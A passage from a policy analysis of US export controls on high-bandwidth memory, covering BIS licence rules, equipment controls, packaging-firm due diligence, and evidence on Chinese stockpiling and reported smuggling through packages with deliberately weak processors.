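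License Exception HBM, a narrow exemption for certain shipments to packaging plants, has a ceiling of 3.3. By the estimates above, it could apply to HBM2 but not to HBM2E or anything newer. The Next Platform mistakenly gave 3.3, rather than 2, as the limit for HBM going to China.

Under the package provision, one HBM3 stack in a package of 450 square millimetres, about 21 millimetres on each side, has a density of 1.8. On a literal reading, 3A090.c does not cover it, even though a buyer could take the stack out again. BIS could presumably close this gap in the formula quickly.

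### Who needs an export licence

An exporter needs a licence to send controlled HBM to Macau or to any country in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. The group includes China, and US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The headquarters of the buyer, or of its ultimate parent company, also matter:

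| Destination | Buyer's or parent's headquarters | Licence needed? | How BIS judges applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, Macau or another D:5 country | China, Macau or another D:5 country | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| China, Macau or another D:5 country | Elsewhere | Yes | Presumption of approval |
| Elsewhere | China, Macau or another D:5 country | Yes, if the exporter knows or has reason to know | Same policy as for accelerators, normally a presumption of denial |
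| Elsewhere | Elsewhere | No, unless another restriction applies | – |

Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses a licence unless the applicant persuades it otherwise. BIS expected the whole rule, including the equipment controls, to bring only 75 extra applications a year. The number may be low because few exporters would apply for a licence they expect BIS to refuse.

The Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company therefore needs a licence, as its parent does. But the last row leaves plenty of room for resale. In 2024 accelerators also needed a licence for countries in groups D:1 and D:4, but BIS deliberately left HBM out of that requirement. A trader can ship HBM stacks to a non-Chinese buyer in one of those countries without telling BIS, and the authorities then have to catch any onward shipment to China.

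The licence requirement also covers software and technology for making HBM. It does not apply to "deemed exports", in which a company shares technology with a foreign national inside the United States.

Memory made in Korea comes under US law through the advanced-computing foreign direct product rule, which covers foreign goods made with certain US technology or equipment. The December rule added HBM to the goods covered, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) notes. In a parallel rule, BIS presumes that every integrated circuit has passed through at least one machine of the kind covered, so in practice SK Hynix and Samsung need a US licence to ship HBM to China.

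### Memory already joined to a processor

Entry 3A090.c covers HBM only as a separate product. A technical note excludes packages that join HBM to a logic die if the package's "dominant function" is processing. These packages may instead fall under 3A090.a or 3A090.b, the accelerator entries, which set limits on the processor's total performance and its performance relative to its size.

Every HBM stack contains some logic in its base die. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore specifies that HBM permanently fixed to a control-interface die still counts as HBM. This should cover HBM4 stacks even when TSMC makes their base dies using a logic process. Memory would become harder to distinguish from logic if memory makers built base dies that did substantial computing.

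The exclusion works well for a powerful accelerator, which is controlled under another entry, but badly for a package with a weak processor. If the chip is too slow to fall under 3A090.a or 3A090.b, the exporter can argue that 3A090.c doesn't apply either, because the package's main function is processing. BIS considered the controls on the larger product sufficient, but those controls are based on the processor's performance, regardless of how much memory is attached to it. Tom's Hardware's *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole to bring banned HBM* reports that smugglers have used this route.

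Whether such exports are legal depends on the meaning of "dominant function", and BIS's explanation of the rule gives no test for it. If someone attaches four large stacks to a nominal processor, the package's dominant function is arguably storage, so the exporter already needed a licence, but a prosecutor would have to convince a court of this. BIS could make enforcement easier by limiting memory bandwidth for every package, whatever its processor. The April 2025 licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 worked in a similar way, but the government imposed it in a notice to the company.

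### Equipment for making and packaging HBM

A country that cannot buy HBM may try to make it, so the December rule also covers some of the machines involved. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* counts the new restrictions on equipment for HBM, DRAM and advanced packaging as one of eight major actions. Two entries concern the through-silicon vias that connect a stack's layers:

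- 3B001.c.4 covers machines that etch the holes for the vias. It applies to equipment designed for holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide, with less than 2% variation and an etching speed above 7 micrometres a minute.
- 3B001.c.3 covers machines for the "reveal etch", which removes silicon from the back of a wafer until the vias show. These machines detect when to stop and correct for uneven grinding.

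Entry 3B001.c.4 covers an etching machine only if it meets all the listed criteria. A manufacturer could cut the same holes with a machine that etches more slowly or less evenly, but it would produce less and waste more. BIS based the numbers in the criteria on what high-volume production needs, so the control is better suited to delaying mass production than to preventing China from making any HBM.

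Both entries generally require a licence for shipments to China, as does a new entry for software for designing packages with several dies. Some tools for making DRAM come under looser terms. Entry 3B993.c.2, for example, covers machines that etch the deep, narrow capacitors in which advanced DRAM stores its bits. It requires a licence only for certain companies on the Entity List, the US government's list of organisations under special restrictions, and not for China as a whole. BIS kept these terms looser because it believes factories making older chips have legitimate uses for the same machines.

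Separate restrictions apply to Chinese factories that make "advanced-node" chips, and the December rule changed which DRAM counts as advanced. The old test depended on the size of circuit features, so a factory could stack older DRAM into HBM without meeting it. Under the new definition, DRAM was advanced if its memory cells were smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or if it held more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre of footprint. A single SK Hynix HBM3 die, at 0.16 gigabits, falls short of the density test. Eight of them stacked on the same footprint hold 1.28 gigabits per square millimetre, more than four times the limit. (A note on measuring density refers to gigabytes instead of gigabits. This looks like a slip, but on a literal reading the same stack would score 0.16 and pass below the limit.)

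#### What the equipment controls leave out

BIS's account of the new equipment controls lists no bonding machines, although the yield of tall stacks depends heavily on them. It does not list even those for hybrid bonding, a newer method that joins copper pads directly, without bumps, and makes taller stacks possible. Under these entries, a Chinese memory maker would have trouble importing the best via etchers but could still import the machines that bond the finished dies.

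The etching controls also cover foreign-made machines, even ones whose only link to US technology is a chip inside them. But BIS exempts companies shipping from 33 countries, including Japan, the Netherlands and Germany, unless they or their parents are headquartered in China, Macau or another D:5 country. A Japanese toolmaker can therefore send a Japanese-made via etcher to China without a US licence, whether or not Japan controls that machine. Korea and Taiwan are not among the 33, so their companies are exempt only if their governments adopt equivalent controls. The exemption avoids a dispute with close allies, but it makes the strength of the control depend partly on them. It does not apply to HBM, so stacks made in Japan need the same licence as stacks made in Korea.

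BIS also added 140 organisations to the Entity List on the same day, according to Covington, but left out CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker. CXMT is still subject to the China-wide equipment controls and the restrictions on US goods for advanced-node factories, but it did not receive the Footnote 5 designation, which extends US law to many more foreign-made tools. A foreign supplier of the capacitor etchers in 3B993.c.2 could therefore often sell to CXMT without a BIS licence, while the same sale to a designated company could require one.

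### Keys that unlock hardware

The December rule also clarified that a digital key needs the same export authorisation as the software or hardware it unlocks, whether the key grants access or renews existing permission. If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has licensed the product, that licence also covers the key until the licence expires, unless its terms exclude the key. BIS gives chip-design software as an important example.

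A software key can need a licence even when the original product did not. Suppose a company legally buys a machine that needs a new key every year, and BIS later adds the company to the Entity List. The supplier then needs a licence to send the next key, and BIS can stop the renewals by refusing it, without having to recover the machine.

An operating licence for an accelerator would be a similar kind of key. BIS could require a US company to get the same authorisation to send a renewal to a data centre in China as to send the accelerator itself. The rule is useful groundwork, but it does not require anyone to build accelerators that need keys, and BIS would have no renewal to block for an accelerator that runs without one.

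It is also unclear whether the provision covers keys for accelerators that slow down without a key instead of stopping. The provision does not apply to keys that unlock dormant functions in a product that already works, which BIS treats under older policies that vary by product. A key that restarts a disabled accelerator clearly gives access to the hardware. But if the accelerator still runs at a tenth of its speed without the key, its owner could argue that the key only unlocks a dormant function. BIS asked the public to comment on how the two kinds of key relate. A government planning to use operating licences would do well to settle this first.

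### What is in force in December 2026

The HBM controls are still in force. All provisions of the December rule had taken effect by the end of 2024, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS’s December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*, and the latest BIS rule still has a separate entry for HBM. BIS amended and clarified the controls in January 2025 through *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, which also gave chip factories and packagers new duties to check their customers. In February, BIS corrected entry 3A090 in a notice with the same title.

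In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened policy on finished accelerators by moving certain chips for China to case-by-case review. The H200 licences that followed in February allow some Chinese customers to obtain HBM3E inside an accelerator. The same memory exported as separate stacks comes under 3A090.c, which carries a presumption of denial.

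The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then tightened the rules on accelerators with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to supply data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, though Morrison Foerster notes that this requirement excludes HBM. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might divert them. BIS added these five countries to a paragraph of the regulations that has excluded HBM since 2024, so HBM stacks not packaged with a processor can probably still go to non-Chinese buyers there without a licence.

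The November rule also formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that the government never enforced. But according to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept the worldwide scope of the advanced-computing foreign direct product rule. The HBM controls rely on that rule to cover memory made in Korea.

Another measure, now suspended, would apply Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations, which would make it harder to buy equipment through subsidiaries. The Bureau of Industry and Security had suspended it until 9 November 2026, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027.

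The status of one permission is unclear. The December 2024 rule created a temporary general licence, which companies can use without applying, for HBM sent to China for assembly, testing and similar work. The company doing the work had to be headquartered outside China, Macau and the other D:5 countries, and any accelerators it made with the HBM had to go to customers outside those places. The permission was due to expire on 31 December 2026. Yet the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 736*, as it stood in May 2026, marks the whole paragraph that had contained the permission as "[Reserved]", meaning it is empty. A likely explanation is that the permission disappeared with the paragraph, which the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) had created only until 1 January 2026.

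A cautious exporter would treat the general licence as no longer available. Without it, foreign companies with packaging or test plants in China would need to obtain an individual licence, which BIS reviews with a presumption of approval, or qualify for License Exception HBM. Chinese buyers could never use the general licence.

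## Which rules already make packaging firms check and count chips?

Two US rules already make packaging firms check or track the chips they handle. License Exception HBM, part of the December 2024 controls, lets some older memory go to China without an export licence if the companies involved keep track of it. The other rule, from January 2025, relies partly on packagers to confirm that a chip is too small to be a powerful AI accelerator. A government that wanted packagers to check for hardware that enforces operating licences would probably start from these procedures, although neither rule concerns such licences.

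### License Exception HBM

*License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)*, section 740.25 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's export regulations, applies only to stacks with a bandwidth density below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, so it probably covers only HBM2.

The seller must be based in the United States or in Country Group A:5, a list of close US partners that includes South Korea. It must not have a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron all qualify.

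Suppose a Korean memory maker sells 10,000 HBM2 stacks to a company that designs network chips, and the company has hired a packaging plant in China. The sale would go like this:

1. The designer buys the stacks directly from the memory maker. Distributors cannot take part, because BIS considers diversion more likely when they do. The designer can be Chinese, as long as no other restriction bars it from receiving the memory.
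2. The memory maker ships the stacks straight to the packaging plant. Only a freight or customs agent working for the plant may handle them on the way. The packaging cannot take place at a Chinese facility that makes advanced-node chips.
3. The plant joins the stacks to logic dies. The finished packages must stay below the performance limits for controlled accelerators.
4. If the plant belongs to a US company or one from an allied country, it can send the packages to the designer. It must confirm in writing that it has done so.
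5. Any other plant, including a Chinese-owned one, has to send the packages back to the memory maker. The memory maker counts the stacks inside, compares the total with the number it shipped, and then forwards the packages to the designer.

The companies must keep the written confirmation or the record of the count, and give BIS a copy on request.

When it explained the December rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security described the exception as one for packaging plants that US or allied companies own and operate. The regulation is broader because it also covers "any other packaging site" that returns the finished goods.

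The counting requirement therefore applies only to the plants that BIS trusts least. An allied-owned plant gives an assurance, and nobody has to compare the number of stacks going in with the number coming out. The exception also does not affect most of the world's HBM. A Korean company can ship stacks to TSMC in Taiwan without an export licence, so it needs neither the exception nor its paperwork.

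#### What a 1% tolerance would let through

In the example, if each package holds four stacks, the memory maker expects 2,500 packages back from a Chinese-owned plant. If it receives only 2,470, 120 stacks are missing, or 1.2% of the shipment. Any discrepancy above 1% raises a "red flag", the regulations' term for a warning sign that an exporter must investigate. The memory maker cannot forward the packages until it has resolved the problem, and it cannot send more HBM to that designer or plant. If it finds no explanation, it has 60 days after discovering the discrepancy to report the quantities, the companies, the end use and the steps it has taken. BIS expected about ten such notices a year.

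Under a 1% tolerance, the number of stacks that could go missing without being flagged grows with the volume of trade. For 10,000 stacks, the limit is 100, which hardly matters. For 10 million, it is 100,000, enough for 12,500 accelerators with eight stacks each.

A loss like this cannot happen under the present exception because it covers only older memory and packages too weak to count as controlled accelerators. It would become a problem if a government copied the 1% figure into a rule for current HBM. A tolerance of 0.1% would reduce the loss to 1,250 accelerators.

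A tighter limit would be hard on honest packagers, though, because some packages always fail. A plant that scrapped 2% of its output would exceed even the present tolerance every time. It could return the failed packages so that the memory maker could count those stacks too, but a count would not show whether they were the same stacks it had sent. A dishonest plant could keep the good stacks and return packages containing dead ones. Checking a serial number stored in each stack would make this much harder, but section 740.25 does not require it.

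### The January 2025 due diligence rule

A foundry does not always know what it is making or who it is making it for. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the Chinese company Sophgo ordered an AI processor from TSMC and transferred it to Huawei. TSMC then stopped supplying Sophgo. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Sophgo on the Entity List and issued new rules on how foundries and packagers must check their customers.

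Since October 2023, foundries had been supposed to investigate any order for a product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, under guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS later said this guidance was not enough because it had found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits for accelerators. A customer could order dies with just under 50 billion transistors each and hire an OSAT to build them into something more powerful.

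Foundries also had trouble checking what customers told them. Contracts can prohibit a foundry from analysing a customer's design file, and a chip's performance is hard to work out from the file anyway. BIS therefore based the new rule on the manufacturing process, which the foundry knows, and the number of transistors in the finished package, which the foundry and the packager can establish together.

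The rule works by shifting the burden of proof. Since 31 January 2025, whenever a foundry or OSAT exports a logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process, BIS presumes that the chip is a controlled accelerator designed for datacentres. Most such chips are nothing of the kind. The exporter can rebut the presumption in one of three ways, which WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) also sets out:

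- **The designer attests.** A designer that BIS has approved, or that meets the conditions for "authorised" status, provides a datasheet or other statement showing that the chip's performance is below the limits.
- **The foundry packages the chip.** It does this outside China, Macau and the other embargoed countries, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- **An approved OSAT packages the chip.** The OSAT then makes the same attestation about the number of transistors.

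An exporter that can do none of these must follow the licensing rules for a controlled accelerator. The presumption applies only to foundries and OSATs, so later resellers do not have to rebut it. The rule also excludes chips made on older processes, however much HBM a packager attaches to them.

#### Counting transistors

The foundry or OSAT estimates a die's transistor count by multiplying the number of transistors that the manufacturing process can fit into a square millimetre by the die's area. It then adds up the results for all the advanced logic dies in the package. If a process can fit 100 million transistors into a square millimetre, a die of 200 square millimetres counts as 20 billion, which is below the threshold of 30 billion, but a package with two of them counts as 40 billion. Splitting a large processor into smaller dies therefore does not help a smuggler, as long as the packaging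 firm reports honestly.

This method can overstate the number considerably. In borderline cases, the company may instead use standard design software to estimate the number from the chip's layout file, if it has access to the file.

Packages without HBM get a higher threshold from 2027, presumably because they are less useful for AI and because ordinary chips keep growing:

| Year of export | Threshold with HBM (transistors) | Threshold without HBM (transistors) |
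|---|---|---|
| 2025–2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion |
| 2028 | 30 billion | Not specified |
| 2029 onwards | 30 billion | 40 billion |

The rule raises the threshold from 30 billion transistors to 35 billion for exports "completed in 2027" and sets another for 2029 or later, but has no separate threshold for 2028. BIS probably meant the 35 billion threshold to carry over into 2028, but on a literal reading it drops back to 30 billion that year. Another paragraph reverses the test, making foundries presume that a package with fewer than 30 billion transistors is controlled. BIS's explanation of the rule shows that it meant packages above the threshold.

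#### The approved lists

BIS began with 33 approved designers and 24 approved OSATs. The designers include Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon, Boeing and Texas Instruments. The OSATs include TSMC, Samsung, Intel, Amkor and ASE. A committee of several government agencies decides which companies to approve, considering factors such as a company's record on export controls and its ability to prevent diversion. Companies based in China cannot be approved because BIS thinks they could be heavily pressured to give foundries false information. BIS can suspend or revoke an approval.

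New applicants must agree to let US officials inspect their sites. This may be the most useful part of the rule for a future duty to check accelerators, because it lets the government verify what packagers report. But BIS chose the first 24 OSATs itself, using public information and government records. Those companies, which include the leading packagers of accelerators, may not have agreed to inspections, because consent is part of an application they never filed.

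Designers that are not on the approved list can still be "authorised" if they are based in Taiwan or certain partner countries and have no Chinese parent. For these customers, the foundry must send BIS a quarterly report listing the controlled or presumed-controlled chips each designer bought, by product name and quantity. The report also includes a 21-question form about the company, with questions such as whether it has no website, shares an address with a military facility or pays more than the market price. Any "yes" that the foundry cannot explain is a red flag.

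Only foundries file these reports, and the reports do not have to cover approved designers. BIS therefore receives no regular figures under this rule for the chips that TSMC makes for Nvidia or Google, and none at all from independent packagers. OSATs also have no "authorised" status, so a new packaging company must be approved before its attestations count.

### What the industry objects to

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents nearly all of the US chip industry by revenue, told BIS that the OSAT's attestation comes too early. If the designer is neither approved nor authorised, the foundry needs the attestation before it can ship wafers to the OSAT. At that point the OSAT has not yet made the package, so it can only describe what it plans to make.

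This is a real weakness, because an OSAT could change the design after signing, or assemble something different from what the customer first described. The association's remedy was to drop the attestation when a foundry ships to an approved OSAT, which would remove the check along with the paperwork. A second confirmation after packaging would better address the timing problem but would add paperwork.

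The association also pointed out that only the company doing the packaging can verify the number of transistors. Yet BIS allows firms that only test chips to apply for the approved OSAT list. A tester may be able to tell whether a chip works, but it has no particular reason to know the number or size of the dies inside.

Some of the other requests were for exemptions:

- The association wanted BIS to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, perhaps only if they have no HBM.
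- Foundries make test chips to check their own processes, and sometimes send them to an OSAT and get them back. The association argued that these should not count as exports of possible accelerators.
- It made a similar case for multi-project wafers, on which several customers share the cost of making prototypes. These yield a few hundred dies of each design. As a fallback, the association proposed a limit of 600 dies or ten wafers for each end user on each production run.
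- Manufacturers add "dummy" transistors that do no computing but help to keep the surface of a wafer even. The association asked BIS to leave them out of the total.

A small exemption for prototypes seems harmless, since a few hundred dies would not supply a large datacentre. Excluding dummy transistors is harder to justify. It would make the transistor count more accurate, but someone would have to examine the layout to identify them, and BIS chose an area-based estimate partly to avoid relying on design files.

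The association also asked whether approval covers a company's subsidiaries. This matters for SPIL because the list names its parent, ASE, but not SPIL. It doesn't affect the chips SPIL packages for Nvidia, because Nvidia is an approved designer and doesn't need a packager to vouch for their size. But a smaller designer that relied on SPIL's attestation could have a problem.

The January rule also widened the definition of advanced DRAM that BIS had adopted only a month earlier. DRAM now counts as advanced if it holds more than 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, down from 0.288, if its memory cells are smaller than 0.0026 square micrometres, or if a die has more than 3,000 through-silicon vias. The US-China Business Council's *USCBC Comment on 2024 and 2025 Semiconductor Rules* (2025) argued that this catches ordinary memory that manufacturers have sold for years. It suggested keeping only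 the via test, which would single out HBM much more precisely. BIS had already explained in the rule that its earlier figures came from a theoretical model and missed some DRAM that factories were making.

In the council's survey of its members, 75% named due diligence as one of the main difficulties in complying with export controls. The question covered export controls in general, so the result is only weak evidence about this rule. Both groups also represent companies that lose sales because of the controls, although the association's point about timing does not depend on sales figures.

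### How the rule has worked

The rule changed TSMC's behaviour quickly. In early February 2025, TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Halts 14/16nm Chip Shipments to Chinese IC Firms* reported that TSMC had told many Chinese designers it would stop shipping their 16/14-nanometre and more advanced chips from 31 January unless they used an approved OSAT that certified the product. Sherri Wang's *TSMC tightens restrictions on Chinese IC firms in line with US semiconductor controls* reported that TSMC also required a copy of the certification before shipping. Several designers said they would have to move their packaging to another company.

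TrendForce, Wang and TechNode's *New US sanctions halt TSMC shipments to more mainland China chip design firms* (2025) all cite the same Chinese outlet, ijiwei, so their accounts are not independent. Still, TSMC's reported demands match what the rule requires for Chinese designers, who cannot be approved or authorised. The demands suggest that a government can influence where chips are packaged through a single large foundry, even when the packagers are in other countries.

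One drawback was that some of TSMC's customers might take their 14-nanometre orders to SMIC, China's largest foundry, according to DIGITIMES Asia's *Chinese IC firms may shift 14nm orders to SMIC*. Any that did so would give a Chinese competitor more work and leave the US with less information about their chips. None of these reports shows whether OSATs' attestations are accurate or how often anyone checks them.

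#### Where the rule stands in December 2026

The approved lists have remained in place since the change of administration in January 2025. CustomsMobile's *Approved “OSAT” Companies* shows the list of packagers still in the regulations in July 2026, and CustomsMobile's *Information Required To Be Submitted With a § 748.16 Request* shows the application requirements still there in August.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) originally planned that from 13 April 2026 designers could be "authorised" only if they had applied for full approval. Shortly before that date, its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) postponed this requirement to 31 December 2026, to give companies more time to apply and BIS more time to process applications. BIS expected the extension to result in about 20 more approved designers. The notice changed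 nothing else in the rule, so it adopted none of the industry's requests.

After 31 December, an applicant keeps its authorised status only until 180 days after it applied. On a literal reading, this penalises companies that applied early. A designer that applied on the last day would keep its status until the end of June 2027, while one that applied in May 2026 and was still waiting would lose it at the start of January. BIS may not intend this, since its summary says only that applicants may be considered authorised for 180 days after the deadline.

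It is also unclear how much a foundry now risks if it cannot rebut the presumption. In June 2026, *Regional stability* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations, still showed a licence requirement for powerful accelerators sent anywhere in the world. That requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS withdrew in November. A presumed accelerator may therefore need a licence for fewer destinations than before, though it certainly still needs one for China.

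### What these checks do not cover

The two rules require checks on how many memory stacks come back from a plant, how large a finished package is and who ordered it. These checks would not show whether an accelerator contains licence-enforcing hardware. If the circuitry took ten million transistors, it would make up about 0.03% of a chip with 30 billion, too little to notice in an estimate based on die area. The number of stacks would be the same with or without the circuitry, and a respectable customer could order a design that leaves it out.

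The closest precedent is the higher threshold for packages without HBM. From January 2027, an OSAT that wants to use it must attest that the package contains no HBM and state the number of transistors. The OSAT can be confident about the HBM because it would have attached the memory itself. It has no such direct knowledge of the circuits inside a logic die, because the foundry makes them before the die reaches the packager. To vouch for those circuits, the packager would have to trust the designer or the foundry, or run the finished accelerator without a valid operating licence and see whether it slows down. Neither rule requires packagers to test what a chip does.

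## Have the HBM controls kept memory out of China?

The December 2024 controls have only partly kept HBM out of China. They ended open sales of separate stacks, but Chinese companies had already bought millions, and smugglers have reportedly brought in more since. Some HBM also enters legally inside finished accelerators. Most of the foreign memory in Huawei's accelerators seems to date from before the controls, and that supply is running out.

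### The stockpile

The usual figure for the stockpile, 13 million stacks, comes from SemiAnalysis. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, April 2025) says that Huawei built it up before any ban, with Samsung as the main supplier. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, September 2025) estimates that Samsung sent 11.4 million stacks directly to China, 7 million of them between the announcement of the rule on 2 December 2024 and the compliance date of 31 December. It attributes the remaining 1.6 million to other suppliers and routes.

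AI Frontiers describes the total differently, saying that Huawei and Baidu bought 6 million Samsung stacks before the announcement and Chinese firms bought 7 million in the month after it. The 6 million seems to be the 13 million total minus those 7 million. If so, not all of the 6 million came from Samsung, because SemiAnalysis's breakdown includes only 4.4 million stacks bought directly from Samsung outside that month.

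Huawei's Ascend 910C, its best accelerator of 2025, carries eight stacks:

13,000,000 stacks ÷ 8 stacks per accelerator ≈ 1.6 million accelerators

This number is an upper limit, since it assumes that Huawei got every stack and that every package worked. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stacks and that 80% of packages work, which lowers it to about 1.04 million.

Nobody seems to have counted the stacks independently. The closest thing to separate evidence is from CSIS, whose sources said Huawei believed it had enough HBM for a year's production. According to TrendForce, CSIS thought Huawei might have bought much of this from Samsung through shell companies. Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend accelerators in 2025, so a year's supply is a large stockpile but not necessarily 13 million stacks.

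The 7 million figure is high but not impossible. AI Frontiers values those stacks at over $1 billion. Micron put the whole HBM market at $18 billion in 2024, or $1.5 billion a month, so if Samsung sold them all to China in December, those sales would have equalled about two-thirds of average monthly HBM sales worldwide. Samsung had memory to spare because it had failed to win orders for Western accelerators. Patel and colleagues write that Samsung exported as much as it could "in that one quarter", so some of the 7 million may have left before the announcement.

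Whatever the exact number, the month's delay let buyers stockpile a large amount of memory. Seven million stacks would in theory be enough for 875,000 Ascend 910Cs, more than Huawei's entire output in 2025. Buyers also had earlier warning, since the US government had been signalling the controls for nine months. AI Frontiers recommends giving as little notice as possible in future, even if not all allies have agreed. That would limit stockpiling, but two of the three HBM makers are Korean, and South Korea may cooperate less if the US surprises it.

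Epoch says the stockpile was also largely HBM2E, an older generation that suits the 910C but not the newer Ascend 950DT. Under Epoch's assumptions, Huawei received 10.4 million stacks and had used about 7.6 million by the end of 2025, including those lost in failed packages. Epoch expects Huawei to use up the remaining 2.8 million stacks, enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs, in 2026.

### Memory attached to trivial processors

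The December rule's HBM control does not apply to memory in a package whose dominant function is processing. Within months, Patel, Nishball and Xie of SemiAnalysis reported that companies in Taiwan had used this exclusion to keep supplying China. They said that CoAsia Electronics, Samsung's HBM distributor for Greater China, shipped HBM2E to Faraday, a Taiwanese chip-design services firm. Faraday had SPIL package the memory with a cheap 16-nanometre logic die and sent the result to China, where buyers could remove the memory. Their evidence included a sharp rise in CoAsia's revenue just after the controls began. They considered the shipments technically legal.

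Faraday denied breaking export rules and said it had no ties to Huawei, according to TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors* (2026). Its president said nobody could recover HBM from a package the way SemiAnalysis described.

The due diligence rule of January 2025 would probably not have stopped this trade. It covers 16-nanometre dies, but a small, cheap die has far fewer transistors than the 30 billion limit, so a packager could truthfully attest that the package was below it. The packager could still have noticed that a customer was paying to attach expensive memory to a processor with little use for it. AI Frontiers recommends that BIS tell chipmakers and packagers to treat such orders as a red flag.

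By September 2025, Patel and colleagues believed the Taiwanese flow had stopped, because the companies' revenues had returned to normal. They credited their own work in exposing it, first privately in January and later publicly, but warned that other smuggling could be continuing. AI Frontiers repeated their judgement in February 2026 and added that the incentive to smuggle remained strong.

#### The report of November 2026

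The technique appeared again in November 2026, in The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea*. According to the summary of the article in Stan's *HBM smuggling* (2026), one smuggler runs a chip-design firm whose processors are too weak for any data centre to want. Packaging firms in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attach Samsung and SK Hynix memory to these processors, and the packages pass through Hong Kong as ordinary processors. Workshops in mainland China then remove the memory stacks, ruining many of them.

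The trade now reportedly includes HBM3E, two generations newer than the HBM2E in the Taiwanese case. The main buyers are said to be Huawei's customers. Huawei has told some of them that its next flagship accelerator, the Ascend 960DT, will use mostly Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some to find the memory themselves.

Samsung and SK Hynix told The Information that they comply with export rules, and SK Hynix said it had not supplied Huawei since 2020. These replies don't contradict the article, because a memory maker can follow the rules and still sell HBM stacks to a design firm that passes them on.

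But the evidence is thin. TechRadar points out that The Information's article relies heavily on anonymous dealers and gives no shipment volumes, seizures, company names or failure rates. The Information itself says the extent of the smuggling is unclear. Other outlets have mostly repeated its account, so their coverage doesn't make it more certain.

There is some circumstantial evidence of smuggling. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, notes that Huawei is shipping HBM without naming a source, while no Chinese maker yet produces it in volume. Some of this memory could still be Chinese, since Epoch thinks domestic makers can supply a modest amount. Teardowns have found Samsung and SK Hynix memory in the Ascend 910C, but the stockpile is enough to explain that. Korean HBM3E in a 950DT would be much better evidence, because the stockpile was mostly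 HBM2E.

### From several hundred dollars to $4,000

According to The Information, a broker in Shenzhen said that an HBM3E unit was selling in China for about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier.

HBM3E stacks usually hold 24 or 36 gigabytes. Epoch's smuggling estimates use a price of $15 per gigabyte, which Epoch calls very conservative. At that price, a stack would cost $360 or $540, so the broker's earlier price is close to what a legal buyer might have paid. If the quote is right, smuggled HBM cost little more than legal HBM in late 2025, perhaps because Huawei still had its stockpile. The new price is $111 to $167 per gigabyte, roughly seven to eleven times Epoch's figure.

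The worldwide memory shortage could explain part of the increase. Counterpoint's figures imply that the average price of DRAM per bit rose about 4.5-fold in the year to the third quarter of 2026. If HBM3E prices had risen as much, a $500 stack would have gone up to about $2,250, which is half of the increase to $4,000, and an $800 stack would have gone up to $3,600. The shortage's share of the increase therefore depends heavily on the starting price, which is given only as "several hundred dollars".

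But HBM prices did not follow those of ordinary DRAM, and HBM3E became cheaper over the year to the second quarter of 2026. The shortage therefore probably explains less than half of the rise, though this is somewhat uncertain because most HBM sells under long contracts. A buyer without a contract might have to pay far more than the average price even where sales are legal.

The rest probably reflects the controls, the shrinking stockpile and the cost of smuggling itself. If half the stacks break, for example, the price of each working stack has to cover the cost of two. A tenfold price suggests that Chinese buyers cannot get enough HBM in other ways, so the controls do restrict supply. But by raising the price, the controls also encourage smuggling. Even if only one of every two $500 stacks works, a smuggler has about $3,000 per stack sold to cover processors, packaging, transport and profit.

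We can infer little about volume from one broker's price, and a broker may have reasons to quote a high one. Still, the price suggests that smuggled memory is a poor basis for a large industry. 한 (2026), in *삼성·SK HBM, 중국서 4000달러에 거래"…미국 수출통제 뚫은 밀수 시장*, calculates that the six to eight stacks in a typical accelerator would cost $24,000 to $32,000 at that price. Epoch assumes that a complete Ascend 950DT sells for about $20,000 and an Nvidia B300, including eight stacks of HBM3E, for about $40,000. Few of Huawei's customers would accept such prices if they had a choice, but they might because they cannot legally buy a B300 in China.

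### How much foreign memory Huawei still uses

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026, and divides them by the source of their memory:

| Source of memory | Model | Accelerators in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower memory that is not HBM | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled HBM | Ascend 910C | 430,000 |
| Chinese-made HBM | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 |

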